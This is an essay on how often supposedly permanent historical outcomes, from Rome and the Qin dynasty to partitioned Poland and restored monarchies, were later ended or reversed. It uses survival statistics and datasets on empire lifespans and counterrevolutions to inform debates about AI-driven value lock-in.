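# How Often Supposedly Permanent Historical Outcomes Were Later Reversed

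## What it means to call an outcome permanent

A permanence claim is a statement, made at the time, that an outcome will last forever or that nobody can undo it. Kings have made such claims about their dynasties, legislatures about their laws, and scholars about whole political systems. Many of those orders have since disappeared, and sometimes the things they displaced came back. Some people who write about artificial intelligence argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could keep one set of values or rulers in place for millions of years. An obvious reply is that people have claimed permanence many times before and been wrong. The strength of that reply depends on how often they were wrong, and no complete count of permanence claims is known. Every failure rate therefore describes a chosen sample, and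 even within a sample the rate depends on how one defines "ended" and "undone".

### Endings and reversals in Rome

Rome is the usual example, though it is less clear-cut than it seems. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, published around 19 BC, Jupiter promises the Romans "empire without end", in the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts. Augustus, the first emperor, had commissioned the epic, which helped justify the end of the republic. The empire ended in the west about five centuries later, in AD 476, when Odoacer, a general of the Germanic troops in Roman service, deposed Romulus Augustulus, the last emperor to reign in Italy.

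Here, an order ends when it ceases to exist, whatever follows it. It is reversed only if something recognisably like what it displaced then returns. The Roman Empire displaced the Republic, which by tradition had governed since the expulsion of the kings in 509 BC. When the western empire failed, Odoacer and then Gothic kings ruled Italy, and the Republic did not return. The western empire therefore ended without being reversed, and the loss of republican government outlasted the monarchy that had caused it.

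The empire came back for a while. Justinian, emperor in Constantinople, sent his general Belisarius to North Africa in 533, and the Vandal kingdom there fell within a year. His armies then fought the Goths for Italy until 554. This was a full reversal, since Roman officials again governed Carthage and Ravenna. But war and plague had emptied much of Italy, the Lombards invaded in 568, and Arab armies took Carthage in 698. The editor of Procopius, the historian of Justinian's wars, wrote in the edition on Project Gutenberg that "the fallen edifice could not be permanently restored". One could count this as one ending, or as two endings with a reversal between them.

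The date of 476 for the fall of the Western Roman Empire is open to argument. The deposition of Romulus Augustulus that year attracted little notice at the time. Odoacer, who deposed him, kept minting coins in the name of a rival emperor, Julius Nepos, until Nepos was murdered in 480, and the Senate continued to sit. Brian Croke's *Christian Chronicles and Byzantine History, 5th-6th Centuries* traces the idea of 476 as a turning point to chroniclers in Constantinople.

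Much of the difficulty goes away once we specify whether we are tracking a ruler, a regime, a type of regime or a set of values. The rule of Romulus Augustulus lasted ten months. His regime can be defined in several ways. The separate western court lasted 85 years, from the division of the empire in 395 until the eastern emperor Zeno abolished it in 480, while the office of emperor survived until the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, almost 1,480 years after Augustus. Monarchy, as a type of regime, was not lastingly reversed in the city of Rome for nearly two thousand years. Emperors, Gothic kings, popes and kings of Italy ruled there in turn, with a few short republican interruptions, until Italians voted for a republic in 1946. As for values, part of the Roman settlement has not ended, because the Church that the later emperors established still has its seat in Rome.

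The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any particular individual or regime. That seems right for his question, which is how good the far future will be. But values are harder to date than rulers or states, which have recorded accessions and battles. As a result, historians have mostly compiled lifespans for rulers, dynasties and states.

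### Decrees, boasts and forecasts

People have different reasons for calling something eternal, and the reasons affect how much weight the claim can bear.

A decree is a declaration, by someone with authority over the matter, that an arrangement will last forever. In 532 Justinian and the Persian king Khosrow I made the first treaty between their empires with no stated term, and writers of the time called it the Eternal Peace. War broke out again in 540, after Khosrow accused Justinian of breaking the treaty by courting one of Persia's Arab allies. A decree is good evidence of what its makers wanted, or wanted others to think they wanted, but it is poor evidence of what will happen unless they can also bind their successors and rivals, and neither king could bind the other. Some makers of decrees improve their odds through entrenchment, which means deliberately making an order harder to change.

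A boast calls an order eternal to praise it or to frighten its enemies. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) mentions Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after 12 years. Virgil's line promising Rome an endless empire is phrased as Jupiter's decree ("Such my decree!"), but a poet wrote it for an emperor. More than four centuries later, Augustine complained in *Sermons on selected lessons of the New Testament* that people who promised such things to earthly kingdoms had "lied through flattery". He imagined Virgil admitting in private that he was "selling words to the Romans", and pleading that he had put the false promise in the mouth of a false god, while in another poem he had written in his own person of Rome's impending ruin. As a bishop preaching the kingdom of heaven, Augustine had his own reasons to disparage earthly kingdoms,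 but he was right to distinguish flattery from sincere belief. The failure of a boast is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, because the speaker may never have believed it.

It is hard to judge from a distance whether a claim of permanence was sincere. A few years after the Goths sacked Rome in 410, and about sixty years before the line of western emperors ended, Rutilius Namatianus, a former prefect of the city, wrote that Rome's remaining time "is subject to no limits", as given in *The Poetry of Rutilius Namatianus Part 3* (2014). Readers have often taken his poem for nostalgia. Sophie Kultzen, in *Ordo renascendi est crescere posse malis (Rutilius Namatianus I.140)*, treats it as a sign of resilience in the old western aristocracy, which met the crisis by restoring city life and reaffirming the ideology of the eternal city. If she is right, Rutilius and his class were trying to make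 the line come true, so it was not quite a boast or a forecast.

A forecast deserves the most trust when it includes a date, because then someone can check it. In *De Die Natali* (AD 238), the Roman scholar Censorinus reports a forecast by Vettius, an expert in augury (divination from birds) whom the antiquarian Varro had heard speak in the first century BC. According to legend, twelve vultures had appeared at the founding of Rome. Vettius said that if this was true, the Roman people would reach 1,200 years, since they had safely passed 120. Counting from the traditional founding date of 753 BC, they would reach that age in AD 448. An emperor still ruled in the west that year, 28 years before Odoacer's coup. Vettius was right, but his method gives no reason to expect his other forecasts to be right.

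Undated forecasts are much harder to assess. Censorinus also reports an Etruscan belief that the Etruscan name would perish after ten ages. Each age ended with the death of the longest-lived person born at its start, so the ages had no fixed length (the first seven ran from 105 to 123 years), and nobody could name in advance the year that would prove the belief wrong. In another sermon in the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter, an online library of early Christian writing, Augustine said that Rome's end had perhaps not come yet, but "some time or other come it will". He gave no date, so he could hardly have been wrong. A claim that something will last "for ever" has the opposite defect, because it can be disproved on any day but never confirmed.

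### Two ways of being wrong

False permanence is the error of judging an outcome permanent when it later ended or was reversed, and missed permanence is the error of judging an outcome temporary or doomed when it lasted.

| Judgement at the time | The order later ended, or what it displaced returned | The order lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | False permanence: Virgil's "empire without end" in the west; the Thousand-Year Reich | Correct so far, with no date on which anyone can confirm it |
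| Temporary or doomed | Correct: Augustine on Rome | Missed permanence: Romans who expected the whole state to fall when the vultures' term ran out |

In the last entry, Vettius had offered 1,200 years as a minimum. By the Gothic invasions of the early 400s some Romans took it for a maximum, and the court poet Claudian described frightened people counting the vultures and cutting the total short. They were nearly right about the west, but in the east Roman government survived for another thousand years, as Utah State University's *HIST 1100* puts it, in the form of the Byzantine Empire. That empire has ended too, so "lasted" can only mean that an order stood well beyond the time when the judge expected it to fall.

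People sometimes wrongly think an outcome is permanent, and sometimes fail to notice that one is. Doubters of AI lock-in naturally cite the first kind of mistake. If the second kind is also common, then people's mistakes are a reason to distrust human judgement about permanence, but a much weaker reason to think that permanence is rare.

### Yearly risk

A verdict of right or wrong throws away how long the order stood: twelve years and five centuries both fall short of "for ever". To keep that information, researchers use the yearly risk, which is the chance that an order still standing will end within the next year. Statisticians call it the hazard rate and often write it *h*. If *h* is the same every year, an order gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, through two years with probability (1 − *h*)², and through *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ. For small *h* this is very close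 to

S(t) = exp(−ht)

where S(t) is the chance that the order still stands after *t* years.

An order with a 1 per cent risk of ending each year has a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50 years, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five centuries. Half of such orders would end within about 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the scale that writers on AI have in mind, an order would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million.

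The formula assumes a constant risk, but real orders may be most fragile when new, or may become more so with age. If the risk changes, the sum of the yearly risks replaces *ht*. This matters for claims of permanence, because under a constant risk, however small, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every fifty years, the yearly risks never add up to more than about 0.72, and the order has a 49 per cent chance of never ending.

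Finnveden and colleagues use the constant-risk arithmetic in the other direction. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, then over a long enough period we should expect it to end up in one. The same qualification applies, since if the yearly chance fell quickly enough, there would be some probability that society never stabilises.

### Why famous failures mislead

Famous quotations make claims of permanence seem to fail more often than they do. People remember the name "Thousand-Year Reich" because the regime lasted only twelve. Claims about orders that still stand sound like ordinary official language, so few people repeat them. Suppose that rulers made 100 permanence claims two centuries ago and that 60 of the orders have since ended. If half of the failures but only a tenth of the survivors appear in books of quotations, a reader will see 30 failures and 4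 survivors and conclude that 88 per cent failed, when the true figure is 60. Some failed claims are missing from the record too, because petty kingdoms that collapsed early often left no texts. This is a problem for historians compiling full lists, but it does little to correct the impression that famous quotations leave.

Nobody can yet score a claim of permanence about an order that still stands, but leaving such orders out overstates the risk of ending. Suppose four orders ended after 40, 70, 110 and 180 years, and a fifth still stands after 300. The four that ended lasted 100 years on average, which suggests a yearly risk of 1 per cent. A better estimate divides the number of endings by all the years observed, including the 300 years of the surviving order. That gives 4 endings in 700 years, or 0.57 per cent a year, and raises the estimated chance of surviving a century from 37 to 56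 per cent. Counting every standing order as permanent would overstate durability, since an order founded ten years ago has had little time to fail.

### Lock-in

Writers on AI usually speak of lock-in, but they define it differently. Finnveden and colleagues say that an important feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and significantly less afterwards, with a much smaller set of outcomes still having any real probability. Human extinction is one example, but they are most concerned with global value lock-in, in which many different values could have guided the powerful beforehand, but afterwards anyone with power is very unlikely to adopt any but a small share of them. Lock-in need not last forever, and they include cases that last at least millions of years. The probabilities are those that a hyper-informed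 observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations.

In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. He treats lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this test because it requires first specifying who would make the change. A dictator could abandon his own programme tomorrow, and AI systems built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so. MacAskill agrees, and regards rulers who could alter society but won't as one of the central cases. The probabilistic definition covers such cases, but its proponents concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision from the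 settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to argument. MacAskill adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects of early events.

Holden Karnofsky uses the word more simply. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*, lock-in means that key things about society, such as who is in power or which religions dominate, stay in place indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years". If the key thing is who holds power, the lock-in ends when the rulers fall. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, it can continue after they fall. MacAskill gives the example of a world in which either the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI. The government might later change dramatically, but which country had won could still matter in the long run. Rome is a weaker example of the same pattern. The end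 of the Republic arguably narrowed the political futures open to Italy, and they remained narrow after the western emperors fell, until towns such as Pisa and Genoa began to choose their own magistrates, called consuls, in about 1100.

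## How long empires, dynasties and states have lasted

Estimating the yearly risk that an empire will end requires start and end dates for many empires. Much of the later work draws on dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera began to compile in the 1970s. For *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), he measured the areas of about thirty empires and states between 3000 and 600 BC from historical atlases, using a planimeter (an instrument that measures the area inside an outline) or counting squares, and plotted each one's area against time.

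Few of these curves have a clear start or end, because many states consolidated slowly before anyone recorded them and declined just as slowly. Taagepera therefore borrowed a convention from physics and engineering and counted an empire's duration as the time it spent above half of its stable maximum size. This gives shorter durations than history books do. He gives the Ottoman Empire 390 years, starting in 1525, although his area figures for it run from 1307 to 1921.

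Taagepera considered an empire defunct once a breakdown had lasted more than 30 per cent of its previous life, a threshold he chose "rather arbitrarily". A 300-year-old empire could thus break down for up to 90 years, recover, and still count as never having ended. He also had to decide how to classify the Hyksos, foreign rulers who governed Egypt between the periods he calls the Middle and New Empires and gradually adopted Egyptian culture. He counted them as a break because part of their power base seems to have stayed in Syria and Palestine. Had he treated them as assimilated, the two empires would have merged into one of record length, and his list would have contained one fewer ending.

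Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) reported a median duration of 130 years for 78 large states that had ended. Only sixteen had lasted 300 years or more. States that expanded slowly tended to last longer, but the correlation was weak. The median had not changed in five thousand years, even though the size of the largest state had grown more than a hundredfold between Egypt's unification and the British Empire in 1925. Similarly, most of the nearly 700 sizeable polities up to 2024 in the newer *Cliopatria* database, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries. Relay stations, rotating provincial governors and the telegraph let rulers hold more land, but apparently not for longer.

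### Constant risk

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman used Taagepera's data to ask whether an empire's age affects its chance of falling. His 41 empires dated from between 3000 BC and AD 600 and lasted 220 years on average. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the list. Many of the empires were short-lived and a few lasted very long, in roughly the proportions that a constant yearly risk produces. That risk is about 1 in 220, or 0.45 per cent, a year, whether an empire is 20 or 200 years old. With so few cases, a single entry can shift the result. Leaving out Elam, an ancient state in what is now south-western Iran that is listed as lasting 1,000 years, lowers the mean by about 20 years.

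Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (*Cliodynamics*), also tested whether empires face a constant risk of ending, using 168 empires from the last five thousand years and a database that other researchers had compiled to study trade. The mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210. Under a constant risk, the median should be about 69 per cent of the mean, which here gives 207. A standard test of fit gave a p-value of 0.71, so the data offer no grounds for rejecting constant risk, though Ciliberti concedes that this does not prove the risk was constant. The test was also fairly lenient, because the fitted curve's only parameter, the mean, came from the same data.

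He also measured each empire's size crudely, by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they collapsed. Only longer-lived empires shrank noticeably first, over roughly the last fifth of their existence. If that is right, shrinking territory would have given little warning that a short-lived empire was about to end.

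### A thousand years and ten thousand generations

With a mean of 220 years and a constant risk, the chance that an empire lasts 1,000 years is exp(−1000/220), or about 1 per cent. Strictly, this is the chance of staying above half of peak size for that long, because that is how Taagepera measured duration. The Byzantine Empire stood for more than a millennium by the usual dates, but Arbesman's list gives it only 350 years. Ciliberti's longer mean raises the chance to 3.5 per cent, close to the share in his data. At least five of his 168 empires, or 3 per cent, lasted more than 1,000 years: Elam, the Pandyan dynasty of south India, the Roman and Byzantine Empires, and the Republic of Venice.

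Anyone who promised a new empire a thousand years in 1933 was promising what, at best, a few per cent of empires have achieved. The Third Reich lasted 12 years, among the shortest spans in Ciliberti's data. At Arbesman's rate, only about 5 per cent of empires would end so soon. Its early end is unsurprising, because it invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States within six months of each other.

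In 221 BC the king of Qin conquered the last of his rivals and became the First Emperor of China, taking the new title *huangdi* ("emperor"). According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote over a century later, he decreed that his successors should be numbered from the second generation to the ten thousandth, a conventional Chinese way of saying "countless", without end. His dynasty fell about 15 years after the conquest, under its third ruler.

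Arbesman's list does not show the collapse of the Qin, one of history's best-known cases of false permanence. Its entry for "Ch'in", an older spelling of Qin, has a duration of 290 years, which is longer than average for an empire, so it must combine the Qin with the Han dynasty that followed. The Han ruled much the same territory after a short civil war, and Taagepera's tables track territory.

### Risk that rises and then levels off

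Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found a different pattern in a larger set of states. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Applied to states, the method measures what share of those that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. This risk rose steeply for about two centuries after a state's foundation and then levelled off.

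Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) recounts that the team mainly used data on 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, then checked the result against 291 polities in Seshat, a databank of historical societies. Both sets showed the rise and the plateau. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer told Wageningen's university magazine that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances. The team left out more recent states partly because many still exist and partly because Scheffer thinks modern states behave differently. He would not say whether the pattern holds for them.

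A state's risk of ending stops rising after a while, which allows a few states to last far longer than the rest. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to a Washington State University release on the research, so few people live past 100.

To see what the two patterns mean for an old state, suppose that under the second, the yearly risk rises linearly from 0.1 per cent at foundation to 0.6 per cent at age 200, then stays there. These figures are invented, but they give a mean lifespan of about 240 years, close to Arbesman's.

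| Chance that | Constant risk of 0.45 per cent | Risk that rises for 200 years, then stays level |
|---|---|---|
| a new state lasts 100 years | 63 per cent | 80 per cent |
| a state aged 200 lasts another 100 years | 63 per cent | 55 per cent |
| a new state lasts 1,000 years | 1.1 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

The patterns differ mostly in how they treat young states. In Scheffer's, a new state is relatively safe at first, so its risk of ending in its first century is a poor guide to its risk in its third. If risk is constant, a state's age makes no difference. Risk doesn't fall with age in either pattern, as it would have to for a state to have a real chance of lasting forever. But so few states reach a great age that a slow decline in risk after, say, 800 years could easily go unnoticed.

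The larger samples favour the rising pattern, but the way researchers built them may account for some of the rise. The 324 states come from the collection described in Kemp (2024), *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. It includes only polities whose institutions could work "without relying on the charisma of the ruler". That is a sensible test of statehood, but it tends to exclude realms that fell apart when their founder died, which makes young states look safer than they were. The agreement with Seshat is also weaker support than it looks, because Seshat was one of the main sources for MOROS.

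The plateau also has more than one explanation. If some states are sturdier than others, the fragile ones tend to fall first, which lowers the average risk among the survivors. That average could then stay flat even as each surviving state grew weaker.

### What counts as a state and as an ending

MOROS covers over 440 states from 3100 BC to 2021 and uses dates that historians commonly accept. An ending in MOROS may be a general collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's passage from Republic to Empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Where experts disagreed, Kemp recorded the earliest and latest credible dates. The Byzantine Empire, for example, could have ended in 1204, when crusaders partitioned it, or in 1453. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes a stricter "minimalist" version in which a state ends only if it loses its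 independence for more than 25 years. Even that version does not distinguish a conquest that changed little for most people from a disaster that emptied cities.

Kemp left out 30 polities, including Elam, the Venetian Empire and the Papal States, because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. Elam and Venice are two of the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's data, and the popes ruled much of central Italy for over a thousand years. Dropping doubtful cases is reasonable, but here it seems to have removed several very long-lived polities, which would make such longevity look rarer than it was.

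The choice of cases can matter more than the choice of risk pattern. Kemp's later book gives an average of around 326 years for all states, according to Open Forum's *Goliath’s curse*, but he told NZCity that empires of more than a million square kilometres averaged 155 years. Taagepera found no link between size and durability, but most of his polities were already large. The table below applies the constant-risk formula to four of the published means.

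| What was counted | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Source of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 empires up to AD 600, time above half of peak size | 220 years | 1.1 per cent | Discover |
| 168 empires over five thousand years | 298 years | 3.5 per cent | Ciliberti |
| States of all sizes | 326 years | 4.7 per cent | Open Forum |
| Empires above a million square kilometres | 155 years | 0.16 per cent | NZCity |

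The highest chance is about thirty times the lowest, so no single figure for how long empires last can show whether a particular promise of a thousand years was absurd or merely unlikely.

How long a state lasted also depends on whether a change of regime counts as its end. Taagepera studied states within the same borders "regardless of who rules them", so neither the Russian Revolution nor the Soviet collapse ended Russia in his tables. A study of regimes would instead date the end of tsarist rule to 1917 and the end of communist rule to 1991. Russia kept about three quarters of the Soviet Union's land in 1991. By Taagepera's count, it had stayed above half of its maximum size for 330 years when he wrote in 1997, already far beyond the median duration. He estimated from its unusually slow expansion that it would last until about 2050, but noted that half of all large polities had lasted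 longer than the same formula predicted.

### Emperors, dynasties and the imperial system in China

China has good records of its rulers, dynasties and type of regime over two thousand years, and the three lasted for very different lengths of time.

Half of all Chinese emperors' reigns from 221 BC to 1911 ended within ten years, according to *Here today, gone tomorrow*, a study by the statisticians Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg. Reigns ended at a constant rate, so an emperor who had ruled for thirty years was as likely to lose the throne in the next year as one who had ruled for three. The implied yearly risk was nearly 7 per cent. The length of a reign also did not depend on the emperor's age when it began, which would be odd if most emperors had died of old age. Hereditary monarchs in general have averaged 19 years on the throne and non-hereditary rulers 7, according to *Empire Shapes,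 Languages, and Reigns*, a chapter of Taagepera's 2024 book with Miroslav Nemčok.

The same chapter gives an average of 200 years for dynasties. The Washington State University release gives an upper limit of around 300 years for those in China. The Tang lasted 289 years, the Ming 276 and the Qing 268. But the limit depends on how one divides the dynasties. The Han ruled from 202 BC to AD 220, more than 400 years, with an interruption of 14 years when the minister Wang Mang took the throne. Historians often treat the periods before and after him as two dynasties, each shorter than 300 years, but under Taagepera's 30 per cent rule they would count as one. The Song lasted 319 years unless one splits them at 1127, when they lost the north.

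China's imperial system lasted from 221 BC until the last Qing emperor abdicated in 1912, a little over 2,130 years. Every dynasty fell, and rival emperors sometimes reigned at the same time, but each new ruling house, including the Mongol and Manchu conquerors, took the title that the First Emperor had coined. He was wrong about his descendants, but the office lasted about 140 times as long as his dynasty.

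The fall of a dynasty is therefore weak evidence that the regime will fall with it. If each new house had been as likely to abolish the office of emperor as to keep it, the office would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten changes of dynasty. The founders of new dynasties evidently wanted the throne for themselves and had little reason to abolish it. But people cite China because its system lasted so long, so it cannot be used to estimate how often systems of government last. That would require a list that also included the systems that failed within a generation.

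Even the fall of the Manchu empire in 1912 counts as an ending only by some measures. Taagepera's tables list the empire and the People's Republic under one heading, because they held basically the same territory and the disorder between them was short enough to pass his 30 per cent test. By that measure, the state that the Manchus founded in the seventeenth century still exists.

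## How often fallen states and overthrown regimes returned

Political scientists have counted how often conquered states came back, how often regimes that fell to revolutions were restored, and how often countries that lost some or all of their democracy regained it. The reported rates range from under 10% to about 70%. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the studies counted and how long they tracked each case.

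### Conquered states

About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, according to Tanisha Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), which defines a state's death as its formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Such deaths have been much rarer since the Second World War, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest.

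The "about half" rate is based on few cases. According to Kinstler's (2026) Hebrew essay *How States Die*, Fazal counted 207 states between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 died, most of them violently. If "most" means 34 to 66 deaths, that is about 17 to 33 returns.

Many returns were liberations from short occupations. Fazal counts some occupations as state deaths even when the occupier claims no territory, as with the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. Kinstler objects to datasets that work this way. One lists the Dominican Republic twice because American troops ran the country from 1916 to 1924, and the countries that Germany overran in the Second World War appear to have disappeared along with their people. Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium regained their independence within about five years, and their governments spent most of that time in London. Suppose, for illustration, that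 25 of 50 conquered states returned and that 12 of the 25 had been under wartime occupations like these. Excluding those 12 would lower the return rate from 50 per cent to 34 per cent (13 of 38).

The rate also leaves out states that ended by agreement. According to Fazal's *State Death*, half of the countries on an 1816 map of the world no longer exist. Some were German and Italian states that merged into larger ones and have not come back. Including such states would lower the share that returned, and including rebel or breakaway territories that other governments never recognised might lower it too. According to Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, Lemke's recent book follows these territories since 1810 and finds that many claims about how states arise and die also apply to them.

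According to Fazal, nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of which states return. Resistance makes an occupation harder to maintain and preserves things that could help the old order return, such as people, texts, exiles, institutions or foreign recognition. The Baltic states kept foreign recognition. Before the wartime alliance, Moscow wanted Washington to recognise its takeover of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as legitimate, and Fazal notes that Franklin Roosevelt was willing to delay the alliance over the issue. The United States never recognised the annexation. When the three countries regained independence in 1991, Estonia and Latvia gave automatic citizenship only to people who had held it in 1940 and their descendants, on the principle that the old states had never legally ceased to exist.

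Memories of resistance can last for centuries. The Independent Media Institute's *Dead States, Living Borders* (2025) traces Vietnamese resistance to French rule back to the revolt of the Trưng sisters against China in AD 40–43. Chinese dynasties ruled northern Vietnam for most of the thousand years before 938. It is hard to know how much such memories helped countries regain independence, because historians in a newly independent country have a reason to look for early resisters. Peoples who never regained a state may have resisted just as hard but left less of a record.

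### Poland

Russia, Prussia and Austria took parts of Poland in 1772, Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three took the rest in 1795, after a national uprising failed in 1794. Poland lay between rival powers, a position Fazal identifies as especially dangerous for a state.

In January 1797 Russia, Prussia and Austria signed a convention in St Petersburg that dealt with the debts of the former Kingdom of Poland. In a secret article they agreed to do away with everything that might recall the kingdom's existence. They also promised never to use its name in their titles, and meant to suppress the name for ever. Together they held the entire country, which made the decree somewhat harder to reverse.

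In 1797 Tsar Paul I agreed to a permanent ban on the name "Kingdom of Poland", which lasted 18 years. Napoleon created the Duchy of Warsaw from Prussia's share of Poland in 1807, leaving "Poland" out of its name. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna gave most of the duchy to Paul's son, Tsar Alexander I, who took the title of King of Poland. Alexander's kingdom had its own parliament and army, but the Russians crushed risings in 1830–31 and 1863–64, and after the second they ran it as a group of Russian provinces.

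Many Poles kept the idea of a Polish state alive after the partitions. In 1797, the year the partitioning powers secretly agreed to suppress the name of the Kingdom of Poland forever, Józef Wybicki wrote what is now the national anthem, which begins "Poland has not yet perished." He was in Italy with the Polish legions fighting for France. Exiles in Paris kept up a Polish literature and an unofficial foreign policy. In the Austrian part of the country, Poles won a good deal of self-government from the 1860s, including Polish-language universities at Kraków and Lwów.

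None of this restored the state while the three empires stood together, but in 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Russia. In 1916 they proclaimed a Polish kingdom on conquered Russian territory, partly hoping to raise troops there, and in January 1918 Woodrow Wilson made an independent Poland one of his Fourteen Points. By that November all three empires had collapsed, and on the 11th Józef Piłsudski took command of the army in Warsaw.

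Poland's partition lasted 123 years, nearly as long as the 130-year median lifespan that Taagepera found for large states. An observer in 1900 would have had more than a century of evidence that it was permanent. The Poland of 1918 was a republic, while the old one had been a monarchy whose nobles elected the king. After its border wars, it covered a little over half the area of 1772. The name, language and capital were the same, and few people would hesitate to call this a reversal, although a historian of the Polish–Lithuanian union might.

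Fazal's rate starts in 1816, so it excludes Poland's best-known disappearance, the partition completed in 1795. It covers only the second, in 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union partitioned the country again. Poland's return after 1939 is hard to date. A Polish state existed again by 1945, but Moscow largely directed its foreign policy until 1989, and Fazal's definition depends on control over foreign policy.

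### Old regimes after revolutions

To return to power, an overthrown regime has to overcome people who have just defeated it. Killian Clarke (2023) was the first to count how often this happened, in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, which covers 123 revolutions from 1900 to 2015. The list of revolutions came from the political scientist Mark Beissinger and included every case in which large numbers of ordinary citizens, armed or unarmed, overthrew a regime.

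Clarke looked for attempts to restore some version of the old regime by irregular means, such as a coup, an invasion or an uprising. He counted only attempts that came within ten years and that former officials led or joined. He found 98 attempts against 65 of the revolutions, and 22 succeeded. The old regime returned after 18 per cent of all revolutions and after about a third of the 65 that faced an attempt.

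Violence during a revolution made no clear difference to whether the new government was challenged, but it made challenges much less likely to succeed. The estimated chance of success was about 50 per cent after a nonviolent revolution and 10 per cent after a very violent one. Clarke argues that unarmed crowds win when soldiers desert the ruler, which leaves the old army in place and the new government without its own, while insurgents who win a war bring their own army. He compares two revolutions in Cuba. The mostly unarmed rising of 1933 produced a divided government that fell to a coup after 100 days, whereas the guerrillas of 1959 defeated at least three challenges, including the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs.

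By the dates in Clarke's list, 19 of the 22 successful counterrevolutions began within four calendar years of the end of the revolution. An 18 per cent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 2 per cent a year. That is more than four times the yearly risk that Arbesman's empires faced, and it covers only one of the ways a new regime can end.

Some of the successes were also short-lived. Clarke counts the revolution that ended the Chinese empire in 1912 as reversed, because Yuan Shikai, the Qing court's last prime minister, restored the monarchy. But Yuan made himself emperor instead of restoring the Qing, and he gave up the throne in March 1916 after about three months. In Persia, Mohammad Ali Shah shut down parliament in 1908 and lost his crown in 1909. Fulgencio Batista led the Cuban coup of 1934, and guerrillas drove him out in 1959. The Northern Alliance and the United States removed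 the Taliban in 2001, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Counting only the restorations that lasted twenty years would give a total well below 22.

Clarke's 2025 book, *Return of Tyranny*, uses an updated dataset of 114 revolutions since 1900, according to *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, CDDRL's summary of a talk he gave at Stanford. The overall result barely changed. The book's second chapter, *What Is a Counterrevolution?*, reports that about half of the revolutionary governments faced a challenge and roughly one in five fell to it. Successful restorations grew rarer for years, but that trend reversed in the last decade.

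In the podcast interview *Killian Clarke Warns Counterrevolution is a Threat to Nascent Democracies* (Democracy Paradox, 2025), Clarke says that counterrevolutions reversed about 30 per cent of democratic revolutions and fewer than 10 per cent of leftist and ethnonationalist ones. He also says that counterrevolutions succeed less often than coups, insurgencies, revolutions or independence movements. The revolutionaries have just defeated the old regime, and they can usually defeat it again in the same way unless something shifts the balance of power.

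Whether an overthrown regime returns can depend on whether the new leaders keep the support of the people who brought them to power. After the Egyptian revolution of 2011, the elected president, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, shut his secular allies out of power and tried to appease the army. Many people who had protested against the old regime then joined protests against him, and the army took over in 2013. In Venezuela, when officers tried to undo the democratic revolution of 1958, its leaders called hundreds of thousands of supporters back into the streets, and the officers gave way.

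Clarke chose the ten-year limit because the risk of collapse drops markedly between the seventh and tenth years, and he regards a regime that lasts that long as established. The limit excludes later falls, such as that of the Bolsheviks, who survived every attempt to restore the old order but lost power in 1991 after 74 years. He also leaves out old rulers who returned by winning elections under the new rules, as former communist parties did in parts of eastern Europe. Both choices suit his question, which is about counterrevolution, but they mean his rates understate how often revolutions are eventually reversed.

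### Restored monarchies

Four of the best-known royal restorations took longer than ten years.

England abolished its monarchy in 1649, after executing Charles I, and Parliament invited his son Charles II back in 1660. The House of Lords and the bishops returned with him, but the Star Chamber, the court his father had used to punish opponents, did not. Parliament also replaced the crown's old feudal dues with a tax on drink. Charles II's brother, James II, lost the throne in 1688.

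The French monarchy returned 22 years after it was abolished, when Louis XVIII took the throne in 1814. He kept Napoleon's civil code and equality before the law, and he let buyers keep the land that the revolutionaries had confiscated and sold. Another revolution drove out his brother and successor, Charles X, in 1830. Many of the 1789 revolution's changes to property and law outlasted both the republic and the restored monarchy.

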